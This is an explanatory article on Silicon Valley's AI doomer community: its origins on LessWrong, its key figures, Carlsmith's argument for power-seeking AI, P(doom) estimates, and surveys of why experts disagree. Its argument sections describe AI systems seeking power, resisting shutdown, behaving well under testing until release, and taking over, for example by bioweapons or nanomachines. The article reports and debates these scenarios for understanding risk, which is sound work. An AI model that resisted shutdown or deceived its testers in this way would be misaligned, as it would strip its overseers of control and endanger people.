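# AI doomerism in Silicon Valley: the community behind it and its influence on public debate and policy

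## What "doomer" means and where the community came from

AI doomerism is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence may well kill humanity or permanently strip it of control over its own future. The belief is common in parts of the San Francisco Bay Area technology world, among researchers, donors, protest organisers and some of the people who build the most advanced systems. Most of its arguments took shape in a community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Few outsiders paid attention until 2023. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with everyone's lives. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 100 million views within days.

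Four terms recur in this debate. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe.

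### Who uses the word, and who avoids it

"Doomer" is mostly a word that opponents use. The online explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* defines a doomer broadly as someone who worries about AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and notes that people who think little of this worry often use the label as a put-down. The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan told the trade publication TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. But according to at least one insider, staff at some Berkeley safety organisations used the word among themselves as a neutral name for a cluster of views.

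People called doomers would more likely describe themselves as advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an extract from a late-2025 MIT Technology Review article that drew on twenty interviews. The researchers, funders, advocates and policy staff whose main concern is severe or catastrophic AI risk do form a recognisable AI safety community, but "AI safety" is an awkward name for it because the term has both a broad and a narrow sense. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the obvious definition, which covers any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including a study of algorithmic bias. It finds that people in the field tend to reserve the term for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. It argues that the field should return to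 the broad sense. Yudkowsky had the opposite complaint, that "AI safety" had come to cover respectable academic topics with little bearing on human survival. He promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a replacement, but hardly anyone adopted it.

Other proposed replacements fared no better, which is partly why "doomer" survives. A forum post, *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, argues that the label turns a belief, which new evidence could change, into a tribe that people belong to. The label is also vague. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone with a P(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. The post's preferred substitute is "AI pessimist", but that would also describe the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are pessimistic about AI and scathing about talk of extinction. *What's in a name?*, a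 discussion on a mirror of LessWrong, mentions another candidate, "AI prepper", which the commenter who brings it up doesn't much like either.

Two other groups in the debate are separate from the AI safety community. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible and considers caution the greater danger. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who focus on documented harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Like the AI safety community, its members usually favour regulation, but many of them regard human-level AI as science fiction that distracts from those harms. "Doomer" is mainly the accelerationists' word for their opponents, and they have brought it to Washington. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, said in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives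 were wrong".

Some writers who use the word belong to neither side. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames "doomers" for making AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. He says he is not one himself, but he also calls for much more work on AI safety. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) applies "doomerism" to the speech of top executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

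### From peak oil to AI

The word "doomer" was in use before it was applied to AI. In the mid-2000s it referred to regulars on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which oil extraction would begin to decline and, they expected, cause industrial society to collapse. Some of them stocked up and learned to grow food, while others gave up. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. The word reached a general readership the following year, when Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentators began to speak of "climate doomers".

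That history gave "doomer" a connotation of surrender that fits the AI case badly. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked climate doomism because he thought it led people to do nothing, whereas the people whom opponents call AI doomers mostly campaign, publish, lobby and raise money. Even those who think extinction is highly probable generally believe it is worth trying to prevent. *What is an "AI doomer"?* describes the outlook of Yudkowsky and his colleagues this way.

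The AI sense of "doomer" spread in 2023, along with the arguments it was meant to deride. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a hostile review, calls the idea of human extinction from AI one of the year's most prominent trends and carries a joke byline about "ai-doomerism". Use of the word was uneven for a while, and some LessWrong regulars who knew it only as an insult on Twitter were surprised to learn that anyone said it aloud.

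### From mailing lists to *Superintelligence*, 2000 to 2014

The community began among technology enthusiasts. Around the turn of the century, the people who would later found the first institutes on AI risk met and argued on the internet mailing lists of transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future. In 2000 Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute for AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the institute's change of course to 2005, when it started work on countering the dangers of AGI. Its staff had come to think that a superintelligence might do people great harm, up to and including extinction. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To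 Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the doomer camp and says he "defected from the optimists' camp".

The defection was only partial. Yudkowsky and his colleagues still expected machines of enormous power, but they no longer assumed that such machines would be good for people. Much of the later quarrel over doomerism is about the belief in powerful AI that doomers and boosters share. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, for example, includes the complaint that the two groups differ less than they appear to, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power.

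Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote several hundred blog posts on reasoning, probability and AI, known as the Sequences. He wrote the early ones for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a community site. The readers who gathered there became the rationalists, a movement whose members try to reason better, often by putting numbers on their beliefs. Campos and Schiff list some of its norms: openness to inconvenient truths, high standards for productive discussion, and a preference for calculation when settling what is true or right. Those norms suited engineers, and the culture became prominent in Silicon Valley, where most of the companies now trying to build AGI also started. This proximity explains some of the influence usually credited to the movement's arguments.

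A group of Oxford academics coined the name effective altruism (EA) in 2011 for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its early emphasis included global health and the comparison of charities. Many effective altruists also adopted longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a top moral priority. For someone who expects a very large number of future people and counts them equally with people alive today, even a small cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh most other good works. AI risk, which the rationalists had been discussing for years, fitted this reasoning well. By the early 2010s the two movements shared many members and influenced each other heavily, though plenty of people belonged to only one.

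The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the ideas into academia. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the mid-2000s to study existential risks of all kinds, and he talked with members of Yudkowsky's circle on the mailing lists for more than a decade. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew largely on ideas from the two institutes and took them to a much wider readership. The institutes' two most prominent claims were that aligning an AGI with human values would be an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress would at some point speed up sharply, leaving little time to solve the alignment problem.

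Campos and Schiff report a standing criticism of this founding generation, that only a minority at either institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts risked having little to do with the systems engineers would actually build. Modern chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of human text, have forced some revision of those concepts. But safety researchers still use the terms "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off), and Campos and Schiff see the founders' influence in the government AI safety institutes of the 2020s. They also quote other scholars who call AI safety a "near-monoculture".

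### How far apart the "doomers" are

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Matteo Wong of The Atlantic dates the group's move into the mainstream to 2022, though most of the major events came the following year. In March 2023, Musk, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the New Statesman describes as the language model behind ChatGPT. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Soon afterward, in *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier counted Hinton and Bengio among "the AI safety people". From then on, "doomer" covered people who disagreed about the odds of catastrophe and about what to do.

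Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, hold the bleakest position. The title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their thesis, which is conditional and gives no date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) summarises both the book and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The deadline fits "AI 2027" better. In that scenario, as Wong recounts, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and most people die within hours. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that nobody build superintelligence at all. In Time magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky had already called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with governments willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

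Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the danger is serious and that people can get through it. His long January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, professes a deep belief in humanity's ability to prevail and asks for something like a battle plan. It also tells readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally any quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Still, the Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He is worried partly because political institutions move slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole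 day to say hello.

Amodei has tried to distance himself from the doomers, but he has not convinced critics on either side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of the doomers' worry, accuses him in *On The Adolescence of Technology* of attacking anyone who speaks too plainly so that he can look like a sensible moderate. Opponents of regulation count him as a doomer. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* divides doomers into a hard-line camp of Bay Area effective altruists and a corporate camp led by Amodei. By September 2026 he had given these opponents more material with an essay on the need to "pace the frontier". The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile account, describes the essay as a call to slow AI development through outside monitors, government intervention and eventually an international arrangement that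 would include China.

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a careful developer can keep control of a superintelligence. People within Anthropic disagree about this too. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon that September. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The second statement is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than to his employer's confidence in careful development, although his estimate of the odds is far lower than theirs.

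Hinton's estimate is similar to Hubinger's. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect, and Lichtenberg gives Hinton's own odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10% to 20%. He would not count as a "doomer" if the term required a P(doom) above 80%. He also came to the subject differently. Fortune (2023) reports that he told a conference that year that he had recently changed his mind about the reasoning abilities of the systems he had spent a lifetime studying, and that he wasn't sure a solution existed. In the late-2025 interviews he said the biggest change in recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous.

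Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In 2023 he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. More recently, Obsolete named him among the twenty interviewees and described the group as still convinced that AGI is possible and extremely dangerous. Because that description covers all twenty people, it gives only an outline of his own position.

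People far less prominent than Nobel laureates hold the same range of views. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic that autumn in a park the organiser chose mainly because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people came. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, preferred heavy regulation and legal liability, similar to the rules for people who keep dangerous animals. Skye Gunasekaran, a researcher at a software company, called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a great deal, but she too supported international cooperation to slow the race. She said there were plenty of reasons for it in this year's hacking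 incidents, "without even talking about the end of the world".

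## How the case for catastrophe became a set of phrases and numbers

Yudkowsky, Amodei and Hinton give very different odds of catastrophe, but they are arguing about roughly the same chain of reasoning. Its most careful statement comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to set down the argument behind most of the worry in a form that people could attack premise by premise. The main steps are these:

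1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good aims.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power and impossible to achieve after a shutdown, so a capable planner has reason to seek power and avoid shutdown.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the aim its makers intended.
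5. The first serious failure may be final, because a system that has taken control will not give people a second try.

### Objections and replies

Carlsmith's case for expecting such systems starts with the limits of the human brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Companies also have commercial reasons to build machines that plan. Many experts doubt that today's methods will lead to such systems. In Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. The argument can still hold, since it doesn't depend on any particular method. A better objection is that companies may get what they want from collections of narrow tools that don't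 plan. This possibility accounts for most of the 20% chance Carlsmith gives to there being no strong incentive to build planning systems. But he thinks planning helps with many valuable tasks, and that it may appear as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated, whether or not anyone wants it.

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. In Bostrom's version, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. As it gets smarter, it gets better at losing, but it never decides that winning, or reducing poverty, would be a worthier aim. The thesis is weak in that it only covers what is possible in principle. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the observation that intelligence and good aims could still go together in practice. Intelligent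 agents might also learn that cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds the history of atrocities by clever people discouraging on this point, and he notes that the incentive to cooperate weakens when one party is much stronger than the other.

The step about power changes the feared scenario from an accident to a contest between people and AI. It relies on what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as money, influence and staying switched on. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up crew. Some researchers have tried to prove this tendency mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems and shows how they arise in two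 of them, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If he is right, the theorems don't prove the informal argument, but it may still be true. Carlsmith's version doesn't use the theorems, and he deliberately avoids the mathematics of goal-maximising agents.

Another objection is that a system can be very good at one thing without being strategic in general. Carlsmith raises it in an exchange with Soares, using the example of a squirrel, which buries nuts for the winter but doesn't take other steps that would help it survive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) replies that any system able to design something that works in the real world must focus on the consequences of its choices, which he counts as planning. He concedes that if a squirrel-like system could do the work that matters most, building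 one should be everyone's top priority, but he doesn't expect it to be possible.

Doubts about training are harder to settle. Developers of modern AI search through possible systems for one that scores well on measured behaviour, but they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives that produce the score. So a system that shares the intended aim can look identical to one that has only learned to pass its tests. Carlsmith doubts that this rules out safe systems. He argues that a system can have imperfect aims as long as they don't lead it to seek power in the situations it meets, and that developers can limit its abilities and monitor what it does. He thinks selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing should catch many problems.

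Testing works less well on a system that can tell a test from real use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Such a system could behave well until its release. Developers might also release a system they have doubts about because a competitor is about to release its own.

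The claim that the first failure may be final goes against most engineering experience. A sceptical column in To Vima points out that an electric switch must prove itself millions of times in less important places before anyone puts it in a nuclear power plant. It expects AI to earn trust the same way, by recommending television programmes and predicting the side effects of drugs before it controls anything dangerous. Carlsmith also expects warnings before a disaster, and he thinks governments could react strongly to them, as some countries did when they cut back nuclear power after accidents. He sees three ways these safeguards could fail. Abilities might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, careful developers might lose ground to careless ones, or a system might behave well for years after its release because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk.

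Soares is far more pessimistic. He thinks a capable enough AI could design microscopic machines that spread silently into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. The main obstacle to building them, he thinks, is the thinking required, and such an AI could do plenty of it. In his view, a design that is 90% right would not do 90% of the damage, so the danger could arrive without much visible build-up. Carlsmith isn't sure, because early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved over decades, and nanotechnology that almost works might already do impressive things that people would notice. Much of the disagreement about doom depends on which of them is right about this.

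### Paperclips and other shorthand

The argument reached most people in pieces, the most famous of which is the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, which Bostrom popularised, a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It illustrates two steps of the argument, that a brilliant machine can have a pointless aim and that a harmless aim can still give it a reason to take over. It leaves out the step about training, so it doesn't explain how a competent company would end up with such a machine. The image is now so familiar that the To Vima column can mention an AI that makes paperclips "to the exclusion of all other human wants" without explaining the reference.

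Yudkowsky supplied another standard line, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Carlsmith corrects this in a footnote. An AI would not need to want people's atoms to have reason to harm them, because they might threaten its plans or compete with it for resources. He also qualifies the common comparison with apes, which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so people should be wary of building anything smarter than themselves. He notes that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

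The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reduces the argument to its first step and its conclusion. Stories play a similar role, including the "AI 2027" scenario and Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

The shorthand leaves some sceptics with a mistaken idea of the argument they are rejecting. Field asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One replied that people imagine an AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans, as in the movies. Consciousness does not appear in any of the five steps. Another named the belief that people can simply turn off a badly behaved AI.

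### P(doom), from a 2009 comment to 2023

The shortest form of the argument is a number, known as "p(doom)". The earliest known use of the term seems to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009, three months after the site opened. Tyler was making fun of predictions of doom in general, with the Doomsday Clock as his main example. He called the end of the world probably the most repeated incorrect prediction of all time and wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". He suggested that people who want to save the world need a threat to save it from, and that fear is good marketing. Critics of AI companies were saying much the same about AI 14 years later.

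Yudkowsky was using such numbers to decide what to work on years before the term reached the public. In an online argument with the novelist Greg Egan, he put the odds of badly made AI wiping people out at more than 10%. He added that if someone could show the odds were under 1%, he and his colleagues would set AI aside and deal with more realistic dangers first.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes P(doom) as an inside joke among rationalists in those years. The term spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio. By July a business magazine had shown readers how to work out their own score, and in December The New York Times presented it as a grim new metric for Silicon Valley. People at Bay Area parties began to start conversations with "What's your p(doom)?" In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named their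 record label p(doom) Records.

The answers ranged from below 0.01% for LeCun, who thought an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid wiping people out, to above 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a large 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 14.4%.

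Cosmos Institute objects that these figures are not probabilities in the sense John Graunt would have recognised. Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could check his sums. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a comparable figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats P(doom) as a serious metric, agrees that there is no standard method for calculating it and that each figure reflects a personal judgement. Carlsmith thinks a stated guess is still better than a phrase like "significant risk", because other people can see exactly where they disagree with it.

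### Carlsmith's estimate and the arithmetic of chains

For his own estimate, Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below multiplies these probabilities together.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
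| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Making systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

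He rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. In the original, he also put low and high guesses into the same chain, and the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues heavily selected for worrying about it.

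The probability of a chain like this is very sensitive to small differences at each step. Suppose two people both think each of six steps is more likely than not. One gives each step 90%, so the whole chain has a probability of 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. The other gives each step 60%, which makes it about 5%. In conversation they might sound as if they nearly agreed, but one thinks catastrophe is slightly more likely than not and the other thinks it is unlikely.

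Soares's reply to Carlsmith is a real case of the same effect. Carlsmith had also offered a shorter version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a combined probability of about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined 77%. They are fairly close on whether the systems will exist by 2070, but Soares's figure is 2.7 times Carlsmith's on the difficulty of making the systems safe, and nearly five times Carlsmith's on whether unsafe systems would take over. Most of Soares's remaining 23% comes from the chance that the systems won't exist by 2070.

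Soares also thinks that multiplying a chain of probabilities biases the result downward, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, so each extra step lowers the final estimate. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had already happened. Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real, but notes that a very short chain can obscure how many things have to happen.

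*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, describes the underlying difference. In Carlsmith's conjunctive model, disaster requires all six conditions to hold, while in Soares's disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Multiplying probabilities in a disjunctive model lowers the chance of survival instead of the chance of disaster. If survival needs six separate things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, disaster has a 47% chance. The choice of default outcome can therefore affect the final figure as much as any evidence about AI.

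### What a bare number leaves out

A P(doom) with no deadline means very little. A constant risk of 1% a year gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years and about 53% over 75 years. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade sounds lower than a 50% chance by the end of the century, but at a steady yearly rate it would reach about 55% over 75 years. The risk probably isn't constant, and many people in the AI safety community expect most of it to fall around the arrival of superintelligence, an assumption that a single number doesn't show.

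"Doom" also covers different events. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at around 50%. He put the chance of human extinction at around 20% and the chance of AI takeover at about the same, with some overlap. Days later a British newspaper headline reported only the 50%. A LessWrong post, *taboo p doom*, argues that preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment may require different measures, so a single figure is little help in choosing between policies. One commenter on the post adds that "P(doom)" can sound like the probability that a bad outcome is already inevitable.

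Unstated conditions cause at least as much confusion. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the things the term can mean, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years or within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies soon after AGI or superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off but deadly could honestly give a tiny number for one definition and a huge number for another. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post objects that the figure usually isn't conditional on what anyone does. The odds might be far lower under effective global regulation than with no response, and quoting a single P(doom) makes the risk look fixed.

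Published P(doom) figures are not all the same kind of estimate. Lists of them put Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, at 10% to 90%. That range comes from a 2022 essay about what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, where he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go below 10% or above 90%. Some accounts put Hinton at about 50% and others at 10% to 20%. Both are fair, because in 2024 he said his own independent impression was above 50%, and that he arrived at the lower range after taking everything into account, including other people's views.

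Bengio's July 2023 estimate of around 20% was based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity at scale. Those two numbers multiply to more than 25%, so he must also have considered something else.

Economists who tried to use the numbers had the same difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into four components and builds scenarios to match well-known experts' guesses. It calls estimating the components daunting and does not predict the true value.

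### Why experts disagree

If the numbers mostly reflect private judgements, it is more useful to ask where people disagree. Field tried to do this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

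The respondents fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its owners could control. They tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters had some common ground, since 77% of all respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were overstated.

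Field's most quoted finding is that only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates the gap in knowledge. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it.

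The evidence for that is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had only a small correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, and this could be because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers made up just 9.3% of the sample, perhaps ten people, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The reading exercise also counts against the idea, because none of its four texts produced a statistically significant change of mind. The best received was an extract by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who takes the danger seriously. Field acknowledges that the sample was small and that people already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to respond.

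A different study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, looked at what people say when they have hours to explain themselves. It used transcripts from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show popular in the technology world. Language models broke each guest's opinions about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

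The transcripts contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7% and values only 11.1%. Claims about present facts made up 19%, about half what their share of the premises would predict.

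Their comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrates this. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones, much as a spam filter protects an inbox. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that there is no second chance with an existential risk. They disagree largely about the fifth step of the argument, that a first failure would be final.

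Across the set, pessimists most often described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people. Optimists most often answered that no credible path leads to one soon, or that machines are designed rather than evolved and so have no drive to dominate.

The method is limited because one host chose all the guests, and what people argue in public may not be what convinced them in private. But the main result fits an earlier experiment that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion. Those experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views converged little. Koçak and colleagues think forecasts can still shift as evidence accumulates, but they worry that the two sides will first turn their forecasts into matters of identity and values, which evidence is much less likely to change.

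## How life on and around LessWrong forms and spreads beliefs

Yudkowsky set up LessWrong partly to teach people how to keep their beliefs from becoming part of their identity. The site's reading list, voting system and habits of argument affect which ideas about AI catch on there, as do the offline connections among many of its Bay Area users.

### Shared reading and votes

LessWrong's regular users share a background in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning. Much of the teaching concerns Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting a belief to new evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, so the person should now put the chance at about 43%. Few people do this arithmetic in daily life, but LessWrong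 users take from it the habit of holding beliefs by degrees and saying how far they have "updated", or changed a belief, in response to new evidence.

Many readers found LessWrong through fiction. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction serial that pointed readers to the site. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, a quarter of the 1,636 respondents said they had found the site through the story. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit the story and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk with leading them to join the field.

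Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals, called karma, affect how prominently the site displays them. A vote from someone with a lot of karma counts for more, so established members have more influence over what everyone reads. Users also review each year's posts after a delay. In the first review, they assessed the best of more than 2,000 posts from 2018, under a voting system in which each extra vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's points than the one before. The winners went into a printed collection. The delay gives a post's initial popularity time to fade, but the reviewers are largely the same people who liked it the first time.

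The AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work, is more selective. New members must first win the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in.

### How to disagree

LessWrong users have their own vocabulary for arguments. A person's "crux" is a point that would change their conclusion if they were wrong about it, and a "double crux" is a crux that two opponents share. Their "model" is their picture of how something works, and the "mainline" is what they expect to happen if that picture is right. An "information hazard" is information that could do harm by spreading. The terms direct attention to the source of a disagreement, which Koçak and colleagues also looked for in their podcast transcripts. They also make discussions harder to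 follow for people who haven't done the background reading.

LessWrong users put probabilities on many kinds of claims. Organisers of the site's surveys have asked respondents for the probability that God exists, that we live in a simulation, and that a catastrophe will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One reviewer of a series of posts from 2022 put "decent probability" on its being the year's most important contribution, but admitted to being really not confident of that. People often give a probability more to show politely how sure they are than to report a calculation.

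People who change their minds openly can expect respect for it. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI invoked the motto "keep your identity small" and said that if a stereotypical MIRI belief turned out to be wrong, the institute should drop it. In 2014 Soares reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5%. By a colleague's account, he was more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some of the key people impressed him. He later became gloomier again, partly because he decided he had overrated them.

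### "Death with Dignity"

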